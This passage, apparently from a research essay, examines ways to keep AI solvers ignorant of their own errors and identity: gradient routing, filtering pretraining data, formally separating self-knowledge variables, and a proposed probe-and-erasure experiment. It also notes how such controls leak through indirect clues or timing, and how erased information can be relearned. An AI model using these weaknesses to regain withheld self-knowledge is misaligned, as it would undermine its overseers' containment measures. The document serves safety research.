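There seems to be no published test of gradient routing on self-information, and the main obstacle is labelling the training data. A program can find stories that mention forests, but a base model becomes calibrated by predicting all kinds of text, and no particular passage teaches it about its own errors. Routing looks more practical when training includes explicit self-assessment, because an engineer could send the updates from the solver's self-assessments to a removable part of the network and those from its answers to the rest. The rest might still learn to predict errors, since rewarding right answers favors this to some extent.

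### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning about biological threats by removing related text before training. A keyword list flagged documents, and in one version a classifier then reviewed some of them. The filtering used less than 1% of the training computation. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models performed as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered text, and they resisted up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing knowledge. But they could still use that knowledge when it appeared in the prompt.

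O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. A solver's sense of which questions it will get wrong is like a tendency, because it can come from almost any text. Facts about AI systems are easier to filter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models on data without most discussion of AI, using a keyword list that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for the next stage. The study was about how such discussion affects alignment, not about self-ignorance. A filter like this removes much of what a solver could use to identify itself as a language model, but one sentence in the prompt could supply that fact.

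Scrubbing can also miss indirect clues. A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* described a company that removed personal details from customer data to meet a European legal standard, then found that it could still narrow any record down to about three people.

### Marking variables

In the same post, Byrnes suggested a stronger safeguard. Programmers would mark some variables as part of the world-model and others as self-knowledge, and a formal check would prove that the two never mix. In a route planner, the map would be world-model and the count of computing steps would be self-knowledge. The checker would reject a line that calculated a road's length from the step count. It would also have to reject "if the count is above 5,000, mark this road as closed", because the map would reveal information about the count. Byrnes recognised that timing can leak information too. If two processes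 run in parallel and the map keeps whichever result arrives first, the map may reveal something about the machine. He also thought his design was incompatible with reinforcement learning, which would be a large sacrifice for today's solvers.

This kind of check suits hand-written programs, where each variable has a defined purpose. In a neural network, each number in a hidden state can affect almost every number in the next layer and can serve several purposes at once. Engineers could mark the network's inputs and prove that it never receives a clock reading or its past scores. But a base model can estimate its chance of success using only the question and its own weights, so it would pass the check even though it contains information about itself.

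Cloud and colleagues came closer to marking variables inside a network. They trained a program to compress images of digits, with 0 to 4 stored in one half of the compressed code and 5 to 9 in the other. To test the separation, they trained another network to reconstruct every digit from the second half alone, without letting this training change the code. That network could reconstruct only 5 to 9. This is evidence of separation but not proof, since a more powerful network might find traces of the other digits in that half. The method required labels for what belonged in each half, and nobody has such labels for a solver's information about itself.

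### Testing a claim of self-ignorance

A probe alone can't show whether a solver is ignorant of itself. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found places in a model where probes could predict the model's verdict on its own answer, but changing the hidden states there had no effect on how well the model detected errors. A test therefore has to compare predictors, intervene on the signal, and repeat both steps after further training.

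One feasible experiment would use three copies of an open model with about 8 billion parameters. The first stays frozen. The second trains on trivia with rewards only for right answers, and the third also gets rewards for accurate self-assessment and reads its past scores. The experiment would then have three steps:

1. Train one probe on each copy's hidden states and another on the states of a model from a different family. Compare how well they predict the copy's success on questions where the two models disagree, as Ashuach and colleagues did, then swap the models' roles.
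2. Use LEACE to erase the difference between states before right and wrong answers, with random directions as a control. Measure accuracy, abstention and the length of responses.
3. Train each copy further on new questions with the erasure in place. Then fit new probes, including nonlinear ones.

The first step needs a large sample because the likely advantage is only a few hundredths of AUROC. If the models disagree on 10,000 questions and the copy gets half of them right, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.006, which should be small enough to detect a difference of 0.03. Models disagree on about a fifth of factual questions, so the experiment would need roughly 50,000 questions in all.

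| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The copy's own states predict no better than the other model's | There is no sign of privileged knowledge on these questions, though the states may still reflect general difficulty |
| Its own states predict better, but erasure changes no behaviour | The copy contains self-information, with no evidence that it uses it |
| Erasure changes abstention or effort, but not accuracy | The copy uses the information, and an engineer can remove it at little cost |
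| Erasure lowers accuracy more than the random control does | The information is bound up with solving problems, so ignorance costs capability |
| New probes succeed again after further training | The erasure doesn't last unless the weights stay frozen |

If only the third copy has an advantage over the outside model, withholding scores and self-assessment rewards probably works. If all three have the same advantage, it probably comes from pretraining, and those barriers do little to reduce it.

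The final step should also include a direct attempt to restore the erased information. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) does this for factual knowledge by fine-tuning a model on a few paragraphs about the erased concept and then measuring its accuracy. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) tries to block relearning by pushing selected units into a range where their gradients almost vanish. Using this method to block relearning of self-information would require knowing which units would learn it.

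A copy that uses self-information may still lack a self-model. To test for one, researchers could put a record of chemistry failures in the prompt, attributing it to the solver in one condition and to an unrelated model in the other. If the solver abstains more on chemistry only when the record is attributed to it, it connects the record with itself and acts on it. If it abstains equally in both conditions, it may only be treating chemistry as hard.
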